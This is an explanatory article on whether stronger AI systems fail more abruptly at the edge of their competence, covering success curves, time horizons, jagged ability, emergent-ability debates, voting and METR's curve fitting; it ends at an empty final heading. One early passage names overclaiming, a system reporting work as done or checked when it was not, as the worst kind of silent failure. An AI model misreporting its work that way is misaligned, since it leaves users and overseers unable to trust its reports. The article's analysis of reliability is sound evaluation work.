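# Do more capable AI systems fail more abruptly at the edge of their competence?

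## What does it mean for an AI system to fail abruptly?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system fails when it gives a wrong answer or does not complete its task. Every system almost always succeeds at some tasks and almost always fails at others. Its competence boundary is the range of difficulty between the two. Most research on the subject concerns large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Much of it also concerns agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps.

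OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its AI agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability. A more capable system usually fails less often on a given task, but its remaining failures may come with less warning than before. People who ask whether stronger systems fail "more abruptly" can mean several things.

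### The success curve

A success curve plots a system's probability of success against the difficulty of the task. Its slope is how fast it falls. Take two imaginary systems and test each at five levels of difficulty:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual system | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Steep system | 99% | 97% | 50% | 3% | 1% |

Both systems average 50%, so a benchmark that reports only the average gives them the same score. But suppose a user tries ten tasks at level 1 and ten at level 2, and checks every result. They should expect four failures from the gradual system and 0.4 from the steep one. The chance of seeing no failures is about 1% with the gradual system and 67% with the steep one. If they then move up to level 3, either system will fail on half the tasks, but only a user of the gradual system would have had reason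 to expect it.

Steepness can also be useful. Someone who knows where the steep system's boundary lies can use it only for levels 1 and 2, where it succeeds 98% of the time on average, compared with 80% for the gradual system. So most of the harm from a steep curve comes from not knowing where the drop is.

Difficulty also needs a unit, and the choice affects how abrupt a failure appears. Researchers often use the time a skilled person would need. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length, measured this way, at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Suppose an older system falls from 90% to 10% success between one-minute and ten-minute tasks, and its successor does so between one-hour and ten-hour tasks. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the time by a fixed factor, the two declines are equally steep because each spans a factor of ten. On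 an absolute scale, measured in minutes, the successor's decline is sixty times as wide. A user who lengthens tasks by ten minutes at a time therefore gets far more warning before the successor fails, while a user who doubles the length each time gets about the same warning with both systems.

Real curves can be very flat. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 job tasks that were at least partly text-based. Starting from 60%, predicted success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task would take a person ten times as long. They call progress along such a flat curve a "rising tide" and progress along a steep one a "crashing wave", in which a small gain in ability moves a whole range of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success.

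### Four senses of abruptness

An AI system can fail abruptly as tasks get harder. In the table, for example, success collapses over a small increase in difficulty.

Failure can also be abrupt within a run, a single attempt at a task from start to finish. An agent might work correctly for three hours, then misread one file and base all its later work on the mistake. The relevant measure is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. This rate may stay constant or rise as the run goes on.

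Failures can appear abruptly between model versions, when a company replaces a model with a better one and the new model fails in a way the old one did not. Knowing the old model's weaknesses does not help users anticipate this new kind of failure.

Finally, a failure can be abrupt in the sense that it comes without warning signs. The wrong answer reads just like a right one, with no hedge or error message. The worst case is overclaiming, in which the system reports work as done or checked when it was not.

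These can easily occur separately. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of failing in each hour of work. It finishes 95% of one-hour tasks, about 60% of ten-hour tasks and about 36% of twenty-hour tasks, so its success rate declines gradually with task length. Yet each failed run goes well until the moment it goes wrong. With an eight-digit pocket calculator, the success rate for multiplication drops from 100% to zero once the answer is too long for the display, but the calculator shows an error symbol at every overflow, so it never gives the user a wrong number.

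A shallow curve gives early warning only to someone who can see the failures. If the failures of the gradual system in the table looked exactly like its successes, a user who didn't check the results at level 2 wouldn't notice that three in ten were wrong. An update can also change which tasks fail without changing the curve. A bookkeeping agent that used to mishandle refunds might now handle them well but misread dates, with its success rate still at 90%.

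### Why people depend on gradual warning

People usually learn the limits of a tool or a colleague from small errors, near misses and expressions of doubt, rather than from a specification. When work is becoming too difficult for a new employee, they typically slow down, ask more questions and make a few minor mistakes before making a serious one. A supervisor recognizes those signs without much thought.

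The signs come partly from metacognition, the monitoring of one's own performance. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) says metacognition lets people recover from compounding errors even when a machine is better at each step. It also argues that current AI systems lack much of this ability, and that human intuitions about how these systems' performance carries over from one task to another are therefore badly wrong. The evidence about machines is partly anecdotal. In one example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seemed to lack metacognition in a chess endgame even though it had feedback and tools.

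A system's stated doubt could stand in for the small errors that a steep curve takes away, provided the doubt is any good. Four terms describe what "good" involves:

- Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate, so that tasks given 80% succeed 80% of the time.
- Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on the tasks that succeed than on those that fail; researchers usually measure it by AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
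- Abstention is declining to answer or act, or passing the task to a person, because failure is likely.
- Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome.

Calibration is of little use without discrimination. A system that succeeds on half its tasks and states 50% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which half to check. Consistency matters for a related reason. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular, predictable tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

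### Graceful degradation

Engineers try to design dangerous machinery so that there are warning signs before it fails. They use the term "graceful degradation" when a system loses performance gradually, visibly and with limited harm as conditions get harder.

The standard example of abrupt failure comes from nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami rose over the sea defences of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and flooded the equipment that supplied backup power, disabling most of the backup systems at once. Cooling failed and three reactors melted down. A wave that stayed below the defences would have done the reactors little harm. Nuclear engineers call this a cliff-edge effect, meaning that a small change in conditions makes the state of the plant much worse. *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), by the engineering firm SGH, lists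 among the lessons of the accident the need for design margins that avoid cliff edges and for levels of defence that are independent of one another.

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, staff who do not understand the state of the plant, or who see it behave in an unpredicted way, should bring it to a safe state without delay, even if they have not found the fault. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is abstention, ideally in a way that leaves its work so far usable.

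The analogy is limited because flood height is a single quantity that engineers can measure and build a margin above. Nobody has a comparable measure for a language model. One reason, according to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), is that in a large system researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires, or whether the system computes and keeps them. Human judgement of difficulty is a poor substitute, though it is the obvious one.

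### Jagged ability

AI researchers call a system's ability "jagged" when the system does very well on some tasks and badly on others that people would find no harder. Andrej Karpathy popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence". The best-known evidence is a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI help improved their work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes the limit of a machine's ability as a frontier, and says that tasks can lie on opposite sides of it even when they seem equally demanding to the people who do them.

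The term "jaggedness" has taken on broader meanings. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) uses it for unevenness across tasks, larger models that do worse than smaller ones, accuracy that drops with more reasoning, and collapse as problems become more complex. Only unevenness across tasks is jaggedness in the original sense. Collapse with complexity concerns the success curve, and a system could have that kind of collapse without unevenness across tasks, or the reverse.

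People's abilities are also uneven, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jaggedness by comparison with people. It expresses a model's score on each task as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and uses the spread of those numbers as an index of jaggedness. A model that was worse than people by the same amount at everything would have an index of zero. In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average on the same tasks, for an index of 0.91. The example covers only two tasks, so it mainly illustrates the method, but it does show that a stronger model can be less jagged.

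The AI systems of late 2026 still perform unevenly across tasks. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI put its agents' unaided success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The tasks were not matched for length, which may explain some of the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful, even as scores on tasks with checkable answers kept rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that such variation makes it hard to assess general-purpose systems with a single metric.

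Jaggedness can also make a sharp boundary look gradual. Suppose that at every level of human difficulty, a system always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half. Its success curve against human difficulty is then a flat line at 50%. If someone could sort the tasks by what makes them hard for the machine, the curve would instead drop abruptly from 100% to 0%. Mertens and colleagues found that in roughly half of the job families they studied, the time a task takes a person had no statistically detectable relation to whether the models succeeded. Hidden sharp boundaries would produce that result, but so would random failure across all tasks. Telling the two apart would require repeated runs of the same tasks.

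In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) works out how such a landscape affects a user who can't see it. In the model, tasks lie along a line and the AI has correct answers at randomly scattered points. It interpolates between them, but the true answer varies unpredictably, so the expected squared error is zero at each point and peaks halfway between two points, at a quarter of the length of the gap. Gans compares this to a bridge on pylons with alternating spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate an average of six would wrongly accept the bridge based on its published average.

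Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to one and four metres. The bridge is safer everywhere, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. That share stays the same because the example assumes that extra knowledge shrinks all gaps in proportion. A developer who aimed new training at the widest gaps would change it. In either case, seeing the pylons helps users because they can then cross the short spans and avoid the long ones.

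Without that view, users have to guess, and Morris and colleagues expect them to overestimate the model. A person who has watched a model solve hard problems may assume that it handles easier-looking ones at least as well, and so check its output too little. Users correct this mistake only slowly through experience. Gans derives a limit on how fast a user can learn where a model is reliable, and learning is slowest when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. A new model version can then make some of what the user has learned outdated.

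## Why might greater capability make the boundary sharper, or not?

A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but its remaining failures could still fall within a narrow range of difficulty or spread over a wide one, depending partly on how mistakes lead to failed tasks. Some tasks require every step to be right. Some systems vote among several attempts or check their work before answering. Published success curves also usually average over tasks that differ from one another. Simple arithmetic shows how each of these factors changes the curve's shape.

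### Chains of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the system completes the task with probability pⁿ. On a 100-step task, 99% accuracy per step gives a 37% chance of success, and 99.9% gives 90%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step, which someone watching individual steps would hardly notice, turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

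Longer tasks have sharper boundaries only if the change in error rate is measured on an absolute scale. To go from 10% to 90% success on the 100-step task, the system has to cut its error rate per step from 2.3% to 0.1%, a factor of about 22. On a 1,000-step task, both error rates are ten times smaller, so the factor is the same. Length mainly makes the improvement harder to see in advance. A few hundred trial steps can distinguish an error rate of 2.3% from one of 0.1%, but distinguishing 0.23% from 0.01% takes thousands.

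The formula also assumes that the system never recovers from a mistake and that errors at different steps are independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, shows that without independence, the success rate can be no higher than the accuracy of the weakest step and no lower than 100% minus the sum of the error rates. For 100 steps at 99% accuracy each, that allows anything from 0% to 99%. If mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, more of the other runs are free of mistakes, and the success rate is higher than the 37% the formula gives.

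### Does the scoring create the jumps?

The chain formula is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the term for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from small models. A graph of score against model size shows such an ability as a flat line followed by a sudden rise.

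Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produces most of these rises. In their explanation, a model's chance of getting each token right (a token is a word fragment or digit) improves smoothly with size. An all-or-nothing score raises that chance to the power of the answer's length. For a five-digit answer the numbers are:

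| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the top row to the bottom, while the share of perfect answers rises from almost none to nearly all.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers were long. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they added test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic turned out to get a few answers right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed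 emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers concede that errors on successive tokens are not independent, but the formula still matched the general shape of the results.

Results from a later Korean benchmark fit this account. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), which tested 19 models, those trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored near zero, and scores rose sharply above that threshold. A regression fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the strongest models' performance at every intermediate step but failed at the final one, which in one set of problems was a simple division. The paper's explanation is that errors accumulate across the steps.

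Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer such as 37 is no use. A smooth score would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict the all-or-nothing one, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The 2022 paper rescored three tasks with every available measure that gives partial credit, and performance still rose suddenly on all three.

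In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when they used a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct choice.

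More recent experiments suggest that part of the disagreement comes from looking at one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on sums longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could do the task and those that could not. The share that could grew gradually with size, so the average rose smoothly even though an individual series of models could jump. The two groups were still visible under a continuous score. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found abrupt changes during training. A model would suddenly become able to continue a repeated sequence, at a point that varied from run to run and came earlier on average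 in larger models. The researchers then copied the learned attention patterns, which control which earlier words a model draws on, into a version of the model saved just before the jump. Most of the ability appeared immediately, which is hard to attribute to scoring.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, argues that the choice of score or a mixture of tasks partly explains many jumps, but that some are real transitions. The evidence supports this view, but it concerns gains from one model to the next. A sudden gain on a fixed task does not show that a given model's success falls steeply as tasks get harder. Where the chain formula holds, partial results give users a warning that a pass-or-fail score hides, because wrong digits or failed steps start to appear well before whole answers usually fail.

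### A constant risk of failure

An agent's work has no fixed number of steps, so it is often easier to measure it in time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. This means that if it has not already failed, it is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, where minutes measure how long the work would take a skilled human. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, then it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). The horizon is therefore a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

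This follows from the chain formula if a longer task simply contains more steps, each of which can end the attempt. The steps can be long or short, as long as the agent's chance of getting through an hour of work is the same however one divides the hour.

Under this model, every agent's success curve has the same shape. If h is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate falls to 80% at 0.32h and to 20% at 2.32h, so the second length is always 7.2 times the first.

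| 50% time horizon | 99% success | 80% success | 20% success | Distance from 80% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 2.3 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 hours | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours | 23 hours | 20 hours |

On a ratio scale, the stronger agent's boundary is exactly as sharp as the weaker one's, but on an absolute scale it is ten times as wide. Because the slope is gentle, an agent that can do ten-hour tasks half the time reaches 99% success only on tasks of up to nine minutes, as the 99% column shows. Most of what it can sometimes do therefore lies inside the boundary region.

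Ord's evidence came from METR's tests of agents on software and research tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and Ord judged the difference to be within the noise. Exponential curves fitted METR's data about as well as METR's S-shaped curves, but the comparison was by eye and Ord called the results "merely suggestive". The main alternative is a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall during a task. Researchers disagree about which fits better.

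The web version of the essay *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) adds that, whether or not the hazard rate is constant, an improvement that divides it by the same factor at every stage of a task multiplies every time horizon by that factor, so the curve keeps its shape on a ratio scale. Only an improvement that helps more at some stages than at others can change the shape. In METR's data up to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days.

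### Voting and checking

Taking a majority vote over a model's answers can make the boundary much sharper. If a model gets a two-choice question right 60% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of 11 votes is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. On a harder question that the model gets right 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 25% with 11 votes and 2% with 101. With 101 votes, the gap in accuracy between the two questions therefore grows from 20 percentage points to about 96.

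The tipping point is 50% only when there are two possible answers. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with enough votes, the right answer wins whenever it is the model's most common answer. So a model that is right 30% of the time can still get the right answer by voting, if it gives each wrong answer less often than that.

More votes can reduce a benchmark score. Suppose a model gets half the questions on a test right 90% of the time and the other half right 40% of the time. It scores 65% with one vote and 66% with three, but 62% with 11 and 51% with 101, because accuracy on the easy questions is soon close to 100% while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. Chen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, vote on high-school physics questions.

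Checking works differently from voting, and the easiest way to see this is in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. A success rate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a rule under which a model keeps answering until one answer leads every other by k votes. If there is one wrong rival, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ), which amounts to raising the odds to the power k. A checker multiplies the odds instead. Aksu gives the example of a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so that any answer it accepts has four times the odds of being right that it had before. Here is what the two methods do to an imaginary system at five levels of difficulty:

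| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Voting until one answer leads by two | 99.6% | 94% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy of answers that pass the checker | 98% | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Voting steepens the curve around the same midpoint. The checker moves the whole curve one level to the right without changing its shape.

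That assumes a checker that works equally well at every level. If the system checks its own work, it may stop recognising wrong answers at about the difficulty where it starts producing them. With a checker that works up to level 3 and is useless beyond it, accuracy at levels 1 to 5 would be 98%, 94%, 80%, 20% and 6%. The drop between levels 3 and 4 is 60 points, twice what it was without a checker.

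Meyerson and colleagues tested voting on a very long chain of steps, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. They gave each move to a separate call to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the strategy supplied in the instructions, and accepted a move only once it led by three votes. The system made every move correctly.

By their formula, a lead of three votes gives about an 88% chance of completing all million moves if the error rate is 0.5% per vote, and about a 0.01% chance if it is 2%. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes less than a threefold reduction in the error rate, compared with a 22-fold reduction without voting. Voting does not make the curve against task length any steeper on a ratio scale, because the moves still form a chain with a small, constant risk at each one. With this kind of error correction, a system can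 handle much longer tasks, but its success rate drops sharply when the steps get slightly harder.

Digital television behaves in a similar way. The broadcast carries redundant data that the receiver uses to repair errors, so the picture stays perfect until there are too many errors to repair, and then it breaks up. An analogue picture slowly fills with snow as the signal weakens. With one textbook error-correcting code for long messages, the receiver can recover practically everything when 42% of the transmitted data is missing. When 44% is missing, 28% of the data stays missing however long the repair process runs.

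*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) applies the mathematics of such codes to groups of agents that check parts of one another's work, and proves that these networks also have a recovery threshold. In its model, however, an agent or checker can fail only by giving no usable output, for example by timing out. The model doesn't cover confident wrong answers or failures that several agents share, both of which weaken the case for a sharp threshold.

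### Shared errors

Voting helps only to the extent that voters make different mistakes. If a misleading phrase in a question fools one copy of a model, it will probably fool the others. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model this with a common influence that pushes all voters in the same direction. Its strength, ρ, runs from 0 for independent voters to 1 for identical ones. As the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is the probability that a single voter is correct and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

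With ρ at 0.5, the majority is right 64% of the time when each vote is 60% accurate and 36% of the time when each vote is 40% accurate. With unlimited independent votes, those figures would be 100% and 0%, so shared errors make the drop much less abrupt.

In practice, models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent voters, and Li and Hai found that repeated samples from one model behave almost like copies of a single vote. Yet Meyerson and colleagues sampled 10,000 moves of the Hanoi puzzle twice and found no move that went wrong both times. The type of mistake probably explains the difference. When a model has learned the rule for the next move, its errors are random slips, which voting removes. But a model that has misjudged whether a piece of evidence supports a claim will usually misjudge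 it again.

Aksu's result on shared causes shows that the cliff remains at the level of individual questions, and the slope looks modest because it is an average over them. With enough votes, the majority's error rate equals the probability that the shared circumstances leave each voter with less than an even chance of being right. When the voters are copies of one model answering two-way questions, the shared circumstance is largely the question itself, so the error rate is the share of questions that the model usually gets wrong. The majority almost certainly fails on those questions and almost certainly succeeds on the rest.

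### How averages hide cliffs

The same thing happens without any voting, and jagged ability can produce a gentle slope as easily as a flat line. An agent might do ten kinds of office work, handling each kind perfectly up to a certain length and failing at anything longer. Suppose the limits are 10 minutes for the first kind, 20 for the second and so on up to 100. Across all ten kinds, its success rate is 90% on 15-minute tasks, 50% on 55-minute tasks and 10% on 95-minute tasks. The average declines gently in a straight line, even though success on each kind of work drops directly from 100% to zero.

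At each point, the height of an average curve like this is the share of tasks whose limit lies further out. Its slope therefore depends on how widely the limits are spread and doesn't show how sharp each limit is. Likewise, Zhao and colleagues' averages over training runs were smooth although each run had either succeeded or failed.

Mixing also flattens curves that were already gradual. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on every task, but its half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at ten minutes and to 20% at 5.3 hours. The second length is about 32 times the first, compared with 7.2 times if all tasks had the same half-life. The hazard rate also appears to fall as tasks get longer, because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier group. Ord warns in a footnote that a constant hazard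 rate could hold for every task and still not be visible in the results for the whole set.

METR's human testers may be an example. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. (Ord gives the predicted figure as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes. But the testers also varied in ability, and pooling people with different half-lives would also make the success rate fall more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts.

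### What to expect from stronger models

If models improve mainly by making fewer errors at each step, their success curves should shift towards longer tasks but keep the same shape when task length is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The width of the boundary in hours should then grow in proportion to the time horizon.

If the gains come instead from repeated attempts and self-checking, success should drop more abruptly as individual steps get harder, even if the curve of success against task length keeps its shape. Such an agent might work for days on routine material and then fail almost every time on a shorter task whose steps are slightly too hard for it. This effect is limited because voting over more attempts cannot fix errors that come from misconceptions. If training removes random slips faster than misconceptions, as it may, such errors will be a growing share of those a strong model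 still makes.

The effect of mixed difficulty depends on which areas improve. If a developer brings a model's weakest areas up to the level of the rest, the limits move closer together and the average curve steepens. The curve flattens if the strongest areas improve further while the rest lag. Either can happen without any change in how sharply performance drops within each area. The slopes METR fits to agents' results average across areas in this way.

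A rough way to tell these cases apart is to divide the task length at which success falls to 20% by the length at which it falls to 80%. A constant hazard rate gives a ratio of about 7.2. A ratio well below that means success falls faster than a constant hazard rate allows, and since mixing tasks can only flatten the curve, at least some of the tasks must have a sharper boundary than that. A ratio well above 7.2 suggests a mixture of tasks or a hazard rate that falls as the work goes on. A ratio close to 7.2 is harder to interpret, because a mixture of tasks with sharp boundaries at suitably spaced lengths would also produce it.

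## Does success fall off more steeply with difficulty in stronger models?

There is little sign that success falls more steeply with task length in stronger models when length is measured on a logarithmic scale. A single slope shared by all models predicts results on METR's software tasks better than a separate slope for each. In a large study of workplace tasks, newer models had almost the same slope as older ones. Because stronger models can complete longer tasks, a similar slope on this scale means that the range of task lengths over which success declines has widened in hours.

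When a model attempts the same task repeatedly, it usually passes every time or fails every time. A boundary that looks gradual when success is plotted against the time humans need for a task can therefore hide many sharp ones.

### How METR fits a success curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals attempting most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took seconds. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, and the longest tasks took up to 30 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful human times, or a researcher's estimate where there was no usable time. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and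 a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

METR describes each model with two numbers, its 50% time horizon h and its slope β. On a task of length t, the fitted odds of success are (h/t)^β. With a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. The 80% horizon is the length at which those odds are 4 to 1:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, two plausible slopes give very different results:

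| Slope β | Length at 80% success | Length at 20% success | Second length divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 hours | 40 hours | 16 |
| 0.6 | 1 hour | 101 hours | 102 |

Both ratios are well above the 7.2 that a constant hazard rate would give, which suggests a mixture of tasks or a falling hazard rate.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.8 and 1. They also saw a jump in success rates between tasks longer than a minute and shorter ones. The shorter tasks come from a separate collection of single-step questions, so the jump may partly reflect the kind of task rather than its length.

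### One slope for every model

In March 2026 METR published a reanalysis by Alexander Barry, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The top model in METR's data at the time was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.6, while the horizons given above for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, imply a slope of about 1. The lower slope would mean that the stronger model's success falls more gently with difficulty, but the reanalysis gives several reasons not to take the numbers at face value.

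One is a test of prediction. Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and checked how well they predicted each model's results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best of all the methods compared, on both measures of error. Pulling the individual slopes towards their average improved the predictions, and pulling them harder improved the predictions more. Differences between the fitted slopes therefore seem to be mostly noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, repeated the comparison on 228 tasks and 26 models with 12 scoring measures, and the shared slope performed best on 11 of them. This doesn't prove that the slopes are identical, because a small difference could easily go undetected in a suite of this size.

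Failures on very easy tasks also distort the slope. Barry took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this change only improved the results, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply a slope close to 1, similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

The cause is that the fitting procedure heavily penalises failures on tasks where the curve predicts almost certain success. If the curve gives a task a 99.9% chance of success and the model fails, the penalty is ten times as large as for a failure on a task with a 50% chance. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore outweigh a lot of evidence from longer ones. The procedure reduces the penalty by flattening the whole curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on easy tasks and raises it on very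 long ones. There are few results on very long tasks to counteract this increase.

So a single slope can conflate how quickly success falls near the boundary with how often the model fails on much easier tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks were real and matter to anyone who relies on it for simple jobs, but they made its decline near the boundary look more gradual than the rest of its results suggest. A user who sees an occasional failure on a five-minute task learns little about whether the model can handle five hours of work. One of Barry's alternative curves separates the two effects by capping success at 99.5% on even the easiest tasks, a figure loosely based on how often people get trivial tasks wrong.

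An error in METR's own procedure had a similar effect. Until early March 2026, the procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### Errors in the ruler

Human working time is a rough measure of difficulty. Errors in it make success appear to fall off less steeply, because they group easy and hard tasks at the same measured length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Timings also depend on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

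Barry estimated how error in the task lengths affects the curve by adding more random error, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the estimate of the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised that of the 80% horizon slightly, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio between them fell from ten to six. The method is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out anything from no reduction in the 50% horizon to a 60% reduction. But the direction of the change makes sense, and it suggests that the true curve is steeper than the published one.

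The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Excluding the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from removing a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well.

These problems get worse as models improve, because METR has too few tasks that are hard for the best ones. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 1 would fall to 20% success only at 64 hours, but the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so most of the model's curve below 50% success is extrapolated.

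Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship between the two from data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily with each doubling of length outside that range. A model whose boundary falls inside the flat range, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, will therefore appear to decline very gradually as tasks get longer. A later model with a horizon of several hours has its boundary where difficulty rises faster. Comparing the two could make stronger models seem to fail more steeply, even if both respond to difficulty identically.

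### What repeated runs reveal

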